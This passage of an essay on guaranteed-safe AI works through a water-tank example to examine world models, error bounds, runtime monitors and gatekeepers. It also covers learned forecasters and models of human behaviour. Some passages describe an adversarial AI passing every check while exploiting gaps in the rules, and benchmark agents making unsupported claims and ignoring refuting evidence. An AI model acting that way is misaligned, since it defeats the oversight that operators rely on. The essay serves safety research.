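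How hard a law is to discover depends as much on the system around it as on the law itself. GPT-5 found 83% of the heavily altered laws when it could experiment on them in isolation, but 30% when they were part of a complex system.

Those scores also come from tests with perfect measurements. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny random error to the readings, at a noise level of 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 13–15%, and it fell further as the noise grew. The model's formulas still made predictions about as accurate as before, but more of them had the wrong form.

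Giving the agents a tool for running code helped the weaker models and slightly hurt the stronger ones. GPT-5's score dropped from 72.9% to 69.6%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models use the tool to refine the first formula that fits reasonably well and stop looking for others, though their evidence is only correlational.

Yu and colleagues examined errors in attempts by another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25% of all attempts, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support. In 16%, it noticed evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), another benchmark, cites an analysis that found worse results for AI agents in eight scientific fields. They ignored evidence in 68% of their recorded reasoning, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

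Yu and colleagues' tool helps agents drop refuted hypotheses. It records every hypothesis, retests each one on all the data when a new result comes in, and shows the agent the whole record before allowing a final answer. The share of attempts in which the agent kept a refuted hypothesis fell from 16% to 10%.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

A formula with the wrong form can be dangerous even if it fits the data. Suppose the tank leaks through a crack in its floor, losing 0.1 × √*x* m³ an hour when it holds *x* m³. The gatekeeper keeps the level between 25 and 55 m³, so all the records come from that range. An AI system fits the straight line 0.3 + 0.008 × *x* to these records.

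Between 25 and 55 m³, the line is off by at most 13 litres an hour, which is negligible when the town draws at least 5,000. At 10 m³ it is off by 64 litres an hour, and it predicts that an empty tank leaks 300 litres an hour.

This line overstates the leak at low levels, which is a safe error, but another wrong formula may err in the unsafe direction. The engineers could tell the two leak formulas apart only by letting the tank run low, which the gatekeeper exists to prevent. A well-protected system therefore produces almost no data about the conditions in which a mistake would hurt people.

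*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying law. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, then trained it a little more to predict the force acting on each planet. Its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas the researchers fitted to these answers were nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb for continuing an orbit.

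Yu and colleagues' results on DiscoverPhysics are similar. There, an agent must predict the paths of particles in an invented world and explain its laws in words. Keeping a record of hypotheses cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth, but its score for explanations slipped from 0.54 to 0.51.

Models that do know the textbook laws can apply them where they don't hold. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of invented worlds and asked what would happen in them. In the hardest world, the models always got the direction of a change right, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions followed from ordinary physics instead of the rules they were given. A system that models the waterworks this way might assume that a worn pump still delivers the flow printed on its label.

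### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is probably the best large test of learned models, because decades of records exist and every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat the leading physics-based forecasts on many common measures.

In a 2025 PNAS paper, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether such a network can forecast storms stronger than any it has seen. They trained versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. Another was trained without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others without those cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

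All the versions of the network were about equally good at forecasting ordinary global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. An engineer who looked only at its everyday scores would have missed this. The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean still had some skill at forecasting them there, so the network could apply what it had learned in one region to another.

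Later work supports both findings. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region. Sun's group found that GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, had forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead. They traced its success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several learned models with Europe's main physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based forecast was consistently better, and the learned models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be.

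For the town, this suggests training on many towns, since some have had warehouse fires. Such training would help much less with an event that no town has recorded.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that AI systems use for planning, contrasts simulators built from physical equations with learned ones. Modellers can state the assumptions under which an equation-based simulator is valid, while the validity of a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. The survey also describes how planning makes errors worse, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes and so tends to pick those for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

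An AI system that minimises the electricity used for pumping will pump as little as the gatekeeper allows, so the tank's level plus the amount pumped will usually be 40 m³, the lowest sum permitted. Records from the years under the old pump rule, when the sum ranged from 40 to 60 m³, show how often the model was wrong, but they understate how often an error would matter under the new controller.

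### How many clean hours a guarantee needs

To claim that demand exceeds 15 m³ in fewer than one hour in a million, the engineers need evidence. Say the waterworks has one year of readings, 8,760 hours, with no excess demand. If the chance of an excess is ε in every hour and the hours are independent, the chance of a clean year is

(1 − ε)^8,760.

A clean year is 5% likely when ε is about 3/8,760, or 1 in 2,920, and less likely if ε is larger. So the engineers can say with 95% confidence that ε is at most about 1 in 2,920. In general, *n* clean hours give a bound of about 3/*n*.

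That is a weak result, because under the formula for accumulating model errors, a year's guarantee at this ε holds with probability at least (1 − 3/8,760)^8,760, or about 5%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean hours, or 342 years for one tank. AI can read the records faster, but it can't reduce the hours of operation needed to produce them.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a million miles without a failure suggests a failure rate "probably" below one per million miles. The confidence here is about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without a failure. The paper adds that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to future failures.

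Real hours are not independent. If a drought comes one year in 20 and brings 100 hours of excess demand, with none in other years, then demand is excessive in 1 hour out of 1,752 in the long run. But 19 out of 20 one-year records contain no drought, and each of those gives an upper bound of 1 in 2,920, which is too low. The method is therefore wrong 95% of the time, although the engineers believe it is wrong at most 5% of the time.

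Pooling data from 342 similar tanks over a year in which none exceeded the limit would provide the 3 million hours. This would bound ε at one in a million for every tank only if they all have the same ε. Otherwise it would bound only their average ε. The data would be just as consistent with 341 tanks that never exceed the limit and one, perhaps this town's, that exceeds it on average once in 2,920 hours.

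The same drought may also affect all the tanks, in which case 342 records from one summer provide little more evidence than one record would. Tanks in different climates are less likely to have a drought at the same time, but they are also less similar to this town's tank. AI could help by turning hundreds of towns' untidy logs into comparable records and estimating how much the tanks differ.

Knowing how a failure happens can save far more time than pooling. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones. Suppose two pumps can each supply the town alone, and each is down for at most 1 hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for at most one hour in a million. About 3,000 hours (four months) without a breakdown are enough to establish the 1-in-1,000 limit for each pump, though the confidence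 that both limits hold drops to about 90%.

The engineers need to wait only four months instead of 342 years, but this relies on the claim that the pumps fail independently. They have to check that the pumps don't share a power line, a control program or a bad batch of bearings. Language models should be good at searching wiring diagrams and repair logs for such links.

### Learning a distribution over theories

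Yoshua Bengio wants AI to learn a probability distribution over many models, because a single best model gives no indication that it might be wrong. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain the data and answer questions by weighing all of them. It would have no goals of its own. It could also act as a gatekeeper, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of causing harm is too high.

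In a simple case, the engineers consider two theories of the town. Under the first, demand never exceeds 15 m³, and under the second, it does so in one hour out of 10,000. They give each theory a probability of one half, then observe a year with no excess. Such a year is certain under the first theory and 42% likely under the second, so the probability of the second falls from 50% to 29%. The chance of at least one excess in the next year is 29% of 58%, or 17%. If the engineers had kept only the theory that fits best, they would have put that chance at zero.

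In the earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived more cautious bounds based on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In this example, that is the second theory, so the gatekeeper would use 58%.

Real problems have far too many possible theories to list, so their probabilities have to be approximated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two ways to do this. One trains a neural network to generate theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. The other keeps a population of candidate programs and adjusts it as data arrive. Both should get closer to the correct probabilities with more computation, and researchers can try to estimate the remaining error by sampling. People could inspect the theories more easily if each one had to be translatable into ordinary language and back with little loss.

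Neither method gives any weight to a theory it never considers. Murphy's system prompts its language model for new theories when the current ones predict badly. For a tank, the current theories predict well for years and first fail when there is a fire. The language model would have to propose theories that include fire before then, and somebody would have to supply the probability of a fire from fire statistics.

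### Is the world too complicated to model?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI think that such problems are fatal for the systems people worry about most. They make three connected arguments.

The first is that a proof applies only to a symbolic description of a system. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to rule out certain bugs in its software. This could not show whether the landing would succeed, and about half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software. The critics point out that engineers also verify parts of the software in self-driving cars, but have no proof that the cars won't crash.

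The second is complexity. A guarantee that a chemical or a virus won't harm people seems to need a model of the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated about 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell stripped down to a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are larger and more complicated.

Third, even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the world. In 2024, Google and Harvard published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly acknowledges this problem in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone, so they have to come from observation, with cautious allowances for what remains unknown.

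Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a different complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, in which he spoke for himself and not his employer. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but he thinks a world model only moves the problem, since its makers still have to convince him that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

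The standard reply is that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world. Someone who tests a system, for example, assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model merely makes such assumptions explicit. If nobody can build a model good enough to show that a system is safe, presumably nobody can make sure it is safe any other way.

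That only partly answers Hatfield-Dodds. For the tank, threat modelling and world modelling begin with the same list of things that could go wrong. The world model then adds a useful figure, the 55 m³ minimum that a tank with its pump off needs at the start of a one-hour fire. Where nobody can write the equations, people have only the list, and a formal model would add little except an appearance of precision.

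*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. People may also be unable to extract the AI system's understanding of the world from its neural network.

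Defenders of the approach point out that engineers can build bridges that stand for a century without simulating every atom, by following design rules with known limits. An AI system could design a bridge and prove that it follows those rules. Critics answer that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer that wanted it to fall could look for a weakness the rules don't cover and still pass every check. The bridge rules are therefore good evidence that people can model physical systems well enough for ordinary use, but weak evidence that the models would hold up against an intelligent opponent.

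### Tolerating and catching errors

A guarantee can still hold despite some mistakes in its model, most simply if it leaves a margin. The gatekeeper keeps the tank above 25 m³, although the specification requires only 10 m³. If the town draws 30 m³ in one hour, twice the model's maximum, a tank that started within the gatekeeper's limits still ends the hour with at least 10 m³. Running the pump at full power then brings it back to 25 m³ after three hours of ordinary demand. Switching to the wider range of 10 to 55 m³ would give the AI more freedom but remove that margin.

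Worst-case models also avoid errors about probability. If the engineers assume only that demand is between 5 and 15 m³, they can't be wrong about how likely 14 m³ is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends such nondeterministic models for highly complex systems, and suggests combining strong models of the equipment with looser ones of everything around it.

The paper also calls for world models that people can monitor while the system runs. Monitoring can use the result of the last modelling step, a statement of where the model applies, because a program can check it. For the version of the tank model that limits demand to 15 m³ an hour at every moment, a flow meter can report demand every minute. If demand exceeds the limit, the guarantee no longer applies, so the monitor takes control from the AI, turns the pump on and calls the operator.

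On the evening of the warehouse fire, a tank holding 40 m³ ran dry because its pump was off for the hour. With the monitor, the pump would have started after a minute, and the tank would have ended the hour with almost 15 m³. A tank holding 25 m³ with its pump already running would still have dropped below 10 m³ after 36 minutes. The monitor gives the operator about 35 minutes' warning, which helps only if the operator can act on it, such as by opening a connection to the next town's supply.

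A monitor can check only what its sensors measure. Suppose 3 m³ of silt has settled on the floor of the tank. The sensor measures the height of the surface, so a reading of 12 m³ means the tank holds 9 m³ of water. The readings rise and fall exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Somebody has to drain the tank or send down a diver to find the silt.

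## Modelling people and institutions

So far, the town's model represents its residents only by their hourly demand. That is enough for a pump, but not for an AI system that acts mainly through people, such as one that advises residents, negotiates contracts or trades in a market. Whether advice harms someone depends on what they do with it, and the result of a negotiation depends on the other side. A specification that covers such outcomes needs a world model that includes the people who affect them.

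*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Formalising this rule would take a very detailed world model, because many kinds of facts can determine whether advice is harmful. The paper also considers a rule that the AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI add that the modeller often can't tell whose behaviour to model, because a chatbot's reply may reach only the person who asked for it or may end up in a political speech.

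### Why people are harder to model than pumps

An engineer can run a pump a thousand times under the same conditions, but nobody can test a town's response to drought warnings that way. The town has a drought about once in 20 years, and residents who receive a second warning remember the first.

People also react to the model's forecasts. Suppose water demand this evening would be 12 m³ an hour without a published forecast, instead of the usual 10. If the AI forecasts high demand, residents fill their baths, which adds half a cubic metre for every cubic metre by which the forecast exceeds 10. A forecast of 12 then raises demand to 13, and a forecast of 13 raises it to 13.5. Only a forecast of 14 comes true. If residents add 1.2 m³ instead of half, a forecast of 12 leads to a demand of 14.4, a forecast of 14.4 leads to 17.3, and every forecast above 10 is too low. Bank runs work in much the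 same way.

Records from before the AI published forecasts can't show whether the right figure is 0.5 or 1.2. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people adjust to the new policy.

Some people also gain from finding the model's mistakes, so unlike a bearing that wears out, they may look for conditions the engineers forgot. Suppose the town's AI buys water from a neighbouring town and accepts any price up to £2 per cubic metre. A seller who raises the price a little each week will discover the limit and charge £2 from then on.

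### Predicting choices in the laboratory

The most ambitious general model of human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted each choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

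On average (geometric mean), Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person actually made. Models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments gave 57%, and Llama without the extra training gave 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In a game with three slot machines, it gave the actual choices a probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model, although none of Centaur's training experiments had exactly three machines.

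Other researchers doubt that Centaur models the situations people face. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on its four best tasks after either deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse, but were still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* traces much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. In Science (2025), sceptics pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can.

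An AI system changes the situations people face. If a model predicts people's behaviour mostly from their habits, its predictions may change too little when the situation does, which would weaken any guarantee that relies on them.

### Simulating particular people

Survey researchers have begun to use language models as simulated respondents, and the models predict differences between groups fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that, in the developers' own tests, its simulated populations got the direction of these differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Two general-purpose Claude models, given a few examples, scored 82.9% and 80.9%.

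Predicting individuals is harder. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues recruited 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They ran 19 new studies in which each participant and a language model acting as that person's "digital twin" answered the same questions.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
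|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close the answers are on the response scale. It was 0.2 percentage points higher with the 500 answers than with the demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the remaining accuracy comes from knowing how people answer on average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a method that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The average did better in all four datasets. Among people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around the average persisted. So most of what makes a person's answers unusual is stable, and a model could in principle learn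 it. The largest part concerns particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but not cilantro. The language model captured about a tenth of this part, while the person's own earlier answers captured 58%. Training the models further on human answers reduced the share they captured.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. The researchers tested how often a simulation of each person gave the same answers as that person on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and simulations based on demographics scored 60.4%. Simulations based on the interviews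 and surveys scored 72.8%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The newer model may explain some of this large gain. The questions probably matter too, since a two-hour conversation about someone's life and views reveals a lot about their politics and religion. Ahn and colleagues found that language models also captured far more of the differences between individuals on questions about which policies they supported than on other questions.

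The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of how people played games for real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data, compared with 0.21 when participants played again themselves. The simulated players were also more rational than real people. A negotiator or a market agent needs to predict this kind of choice.

Only total demand matters for the tank, so separate errors about individual households largely cancel, but errors shared by every household don't. Suppose the town has 200 households, which use 50 litres an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 50 litres. If a model makes a separate error of about 50 litres for each household, its total will typically be off by 0.7 m³. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' twins differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. A shared error of that size in every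 household's demand would put the total off by 3.5 m³. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people gives about as good an estimate of the average as the twins do.

### Forecasting political and economic events

Forecasters can often predict the decisions of institutions such as central banks and parliaments without simulating the people in them. AI has improved quickly at this. The Forecasting Research Institute tests language models on questions about elections, conflicts, markets and economic statistics. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

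In October 2025, the institute reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Lower scores are better. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament.

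A good forecaster could be a useful part of a world model, but these tests mostly cover predictions of what will happen, whereas a gatekeeper needs predictions of what will happen if an AI system takes a given action. A model may forecast a bond's price well and still predict badly what would happen if an AI system sold a billion pounds' worth of the bonds. Researchers can check ordinary price forecasts against events every day, but they can check a forecast about the effects of such a sale only if the sale takes place.

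The Brier score is also barely affected by errors in the small probabilities on which guarantees depend. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible scores on average only 0.000001 worse than one who gives the right probability. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters was 20,000 times larger.

### How predictable is one life?

An adviser's effect on a person may show only years later, and predictions that far ahead have a poor record. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. They had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other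 four outcomes, such as eviction and the parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

Later work suggests that more data helps with some outcomes. In 2023, researchers in Denmark trained a transformer on national records of people's jobs, incomes and health, and it predicted early deaths better than earlier methods. But some organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge interviewed 40 of the families and found that many outcomes depended on events after the data ended or on things no survey had recorded. Better AI can't extract information that isn't in the data, though an AI interviewer could collect more data cheaply.

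### What a guarantee needs besides accuracy

Predictions of human behaviour will probably keep improving, but a guarantee also needs a model that people can audit, a sound bound on its errors, and some reason to think the bound will still hold once the AI has changed how people behave.

**Auditing.** Centaur adds a small set of trained parameters to a network with 70 billion parameters, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it proposes no mechanism for human thought. Centaur would be at Level 1 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. But Binz and colleagues showed how such a model can help people find an interpretable one. They used an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability.

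1. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, read the data and suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and break ties by following the most reliable expert.
2. The researchers wrote this as a formal model and scored it with a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. It scored 181.7, and Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better).
3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
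4. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, and the score fell to 71.7.

A psychologist can check the final model line by line, so it could reach Level 3. This is the best evidence that AI can speed up the kind of modelling a guarantee needs, but it comes from one experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two options based on four ratings. Residents deciding how to respond to a drought warning have many more options and reasons.

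Researchers can get a sound estimate from an unreliable model by also asking some real people. Their answers correct the model's average error, and the model's predictions for many other people make the estimate more precise. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied how far this reduces the number of people needed. If the correlation between predictions and people's answers is *ρ*, the method removes at most a share *ρ*² of the variance. At Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.2, a survey of 1,000 people plus predictions for any number of others is about as precise as a survey of 1,040 people.

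Wang and colleagues tested whether twins could predict which people respond more strongly to an experiment. The median correlation across 12 classic experiments was 0.028, which would make the twins worth less than one extra person in a survey of 1,000. Twins can fail this test even when they roughly match the average effect. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the average effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for the twins, but the correlation was 0.003.

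**Changed behaviour.** The estimate is valid for the population that supplied the real answers. Wang and colleagues point out that applying it to another population requires extra assumptions about how the model's errors differ between the two. A town that has had an AI adviser for a year counts as a different population from the town that answered the survey. The waterworks could repeat the survey every month, but each survey would describe how people responded to last month's AI. Monthly surveys could work if the adviser changes slowly and its mistakes do little harm, but they would come too late to prevent a mistake that does serious harm the first time it happens.

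### Proving safety whatever people do

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and notes that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. It proposes modelling people nondeterministically, as the tank's model treats demand. The proof then covers a whole set of things each person might do, without predicting which of them they will do.

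This can be very costly. Suppose a burst main has let bacteria into the supply, and a resident asks the waterworks' AI about the brown water coming out of the tap. The specification compares each reply with not replying, which serves as the default. No resident may drink contaminated water because of a reply if they would have avoided it without one. The AI has four options, and the engineers consider three models of the resident:

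- **Anything:** the resident may do anything after any reply.
- **Follow or ignore:** the resident either follows the reply exactly or does what they would have done without it.
- **Wrong amounts:** as above, but a resident who follows the reply may get any quantity in it wrong.

| Reply | Anything | Follow or ignore | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Drink bottled water instead." | Fails | Passes | Passes |
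| "Boil it for one minute first." | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| "Run the tap for five minutes, then drink it." | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first model, even the advice to drink bottled water fails. The model includes a resident who would have left the brown water alone but drinks it after reading the message. This reaction is absurd, but the model has no probabilities, so the verifier can't exclude it as unlikely. The only action that passes is not to reply, and then a resident who was about to drink the water drinks it. The same reasoning rules out almost any advice, because people can misuse almost anything they are told.

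The second model makes the AI useful again, because the verifier has to check only that following the advice is safe. That depends on bacteria rather than people. Boiling kills them, and running the tap doesn't reliably clear them. But the model assumes that everyone follows the advice correctly, and some people will boil the water for only ten seconds. The third model allows for such mistakes, and under it the verifier can approve only one useful reply.

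Choosing between these models still takes judgement about people, so nondeterminism reduces the modelling work without removing it. AI can help with the rest. Engineers could ask a language model to simulate thousands of residents and look for a plausible misreading of the advice that the world model leaves out. Finding one is enough to show that the world model's set of behaviours is too small, even if nobody knows how common that misreading is. A simulation too inaccurate to supply probabilities could still be good at finding such omissions, although it can't show that the set is complete.

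Nondeterminism is much less of a problem when the specification covers only the AI's own commitments. The town can prove that its negotiator never agrees to pay more than £2 per cubic metre, whatever the seller does, because the AI controls its own signature. This protects the budget but doesn't guarantee a good price. Similarly, developers can prove a limit on how much a trading system buys or owes, whatever other traders do, but no such proof covers how its trades affect the market.

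A model in which people may do anything is more practical when equipment or rules limit their options. If each of the 200 households has a pipe that can carry 1 m³ an hour, such a model allows a total demand of 200 m³ an hour, which no pump rule can meet. Valves could hold the total to 15 m³ an hour, but each household would then get only 1.25 litres a minute, a fraction of what a shower uses.

Engineers could also assume that at most five households behave arbitrarily in a given hour, while the others average no more than the ordinary limit of 75 litres each. Total demand is then at most 19.6 m³. The pump supplies 20 m³, so the original pump rule keeps every hourly reading above 20 m³. If six households behaved arbitrarily, demand could reach 20.6 m³, and the tank would slowly drain for as long as that continued.

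If households usually act independently, the waterworks could use its meter readings to support the limit of five. But a message from the AI to all 200 households at once gives them a reason to act together.

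## Choosing which systems to guarantee first

A guarantee for the tank needs a limit, supported by evidence, on how many households behave arbitrarily in the same hour, while a guarantee that a program encrypts messages correctly needs no facts about households. If AI has made proof much faster and modelling only somewhat faster, engineers should begin with systems like the encryption program, where most of the work is proof.

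Two questions help to rank the candidates.

1. How much of the world model comes with the system? Engineers can list every fact the proof assumes. For each one, they check whether somebody has already written it down exactly, whether they can measure it by running the equipment, or whether it depends on rare events or on what people choose to do.
2. How easily can people state the specification? They can write the requirement in one sentence and look for words without an agreed mathematical meaning, such as "harm" or "suitable".

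The table applies these questions to five systems, starting with the one that needs the least modelling.

| System | What comes with it | A requirement people can state now | What somebody still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | The code and a published standard for each cipher | The output matches the standard on every input | What the processor does beyond its manual |
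| Firewall | The code and the message formats | Only messages that the policy allows get through | Whether the policy is right |
| Grid battery controller | The battery's capacity and power rating | The charge stays between two limits | How the battery ages and how the grid behaves |
| Drug supply chain | Records of stock and orders | Stock never runs out if demand and delays stay within given limits | What those limits are |
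| Medical adviser | Published dose limits | It never recommends more than the maximum dose | Nearly everything else about the patient |

### From a cipher to a patient

A cryptographic library is a collection of programs that encrypt data, sign it and check signatures. Published standards define the correct output for each input, so most of the specification already exists. The world model is little more than the rules of the programming language. Ammann lists cryptographic libraries first among her example applications.

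Even here, a model can leave out something that matters, such as how long a program takes to run. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code that proves a message is genuine, and stops at the first wrong byte. It accepts only the right code, so it meets its specification. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is correct. An attacker who can time the program tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ to try every possible code.

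The engineers' model did not include time. They can require the program to take the same steps whatever the code is, and prove that too. The chip's power consumption can also reveal secrets, and they would have to model that separately.

Proofs that extend down to the hardware have less of a ready-made model to build on, because manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions only in prose, over hundreds of pages. Ammann's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals notes that ambiguities in these documents become apparent when two implementations disagree.

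A firewall decides which messages may enter a network. Suppose the town's control room used to send commands to the pump along its own wire and now sends them over the internet, where anyone can try to send one. The messages are easy to model, since each is a string of bytes. The policy is harder to write, because it has to capture which messages the waterworks wants to let in. If the policy admits messages from the laptop of the contractor who services the pump, a firewall proven to follow it will also admit messages from a thief using that laptop.

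Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration of ARIA's tools. The firewall would secure connections between two points over the open internet. He told ARIA that power grids, water systems and air traffic control had moved from dedicated wires to such connections, which exposes them to attack.

Ammann's call describes a related target, a control system for private networks that use the encryption protocol WireGuard. The system would determine which devices may find and reach each other, and the proof would cover adding a device, changing its keys and removing it. So once the waterworks removed the stolen laptop, the thief would lose access. The proof would assume that the waterworks had identified each device correctly.

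A grid battery controller decides when a large battery charges and discharges. Suppose the battery stores 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), charges or discharges at up to 50 megawatts (MW), and has to stay between 10 and 90 MWh to avoid damage. If the controller sets the power every half-hour, a gatekeeper only has to check what the charge will be at the end of each half-hour. At 80 MWh, the gatekeeper allows charging at up to 20 MW. The manufacturer supplies most of these numbers, though they change as the battery ages.

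This guarantee protects the battery but not the grid. Suppose a power station fails when the battery holds 12 MWh. The gatekeeper lets the battery supply only 4 MW for the next half-hour, and the guarantee holds even though the grid blacks out. Proving that the grid won't black out would require a model of the other generators, the power lines and everyone's demand.

A useful claim in between is that the battery can supply its full 50 MW for half an hour whenever the grid's operator asks. The gatekeeper then has to keep at least 35 MWh in the battery, except while it recharges after such a request. Proving this still takes only a model of the battery, and the operator can count on those 50 MW when planning for a power station's failure.

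For a drug supply chain, even the narrow claims depend on facts that aren't in any manual. Suppose a hospital pharmacy orders enough vials every morning to bring its stock, including orders on the way, up to 440. If patients need at most 40 vials a day and every delivery arrives within ten days, the pharmacy never runs out. The 440 vials cover eleven days, which is the ten-day wait for an order plus one more day until the next order arrives.

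The proof takes a line or two, but it depends on the assumption that deliveries take no more than ten days. If a factory closes and deliveries take three weeks, the pharmacy needs 880 vials. People in the trade know how often that happens and which suppliers buy their ingredients from the same factory.

A medical adviser comes last because its specification has to define harm and its world model has to include the patient. Engineers can still prove that the adviser never recommends more than the maximum dose in a published table, which for paracetamol is 4 grams a day for most adults. But an adviser that meets this guarantee could lead a patient who also takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol to exceed that dose. It could also tell someone having a heart attack to take two tablets and lie down.

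### A DNA synthesiser with a list

How much modelling a guarantee needs depends on the claim as much as on the system, and DNA synthesis shows this most clearly. A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of four letters, A, C, G and T. Biologists rely on made-to-order DNA, but somebody could also use it to make a dangerous virus. Engineers might try to prove either of two claims:

- The machine refuses every order that contains a stretch of 50 letters from any genome on a given list of pathogens.
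- The machine never makes anything harmful.

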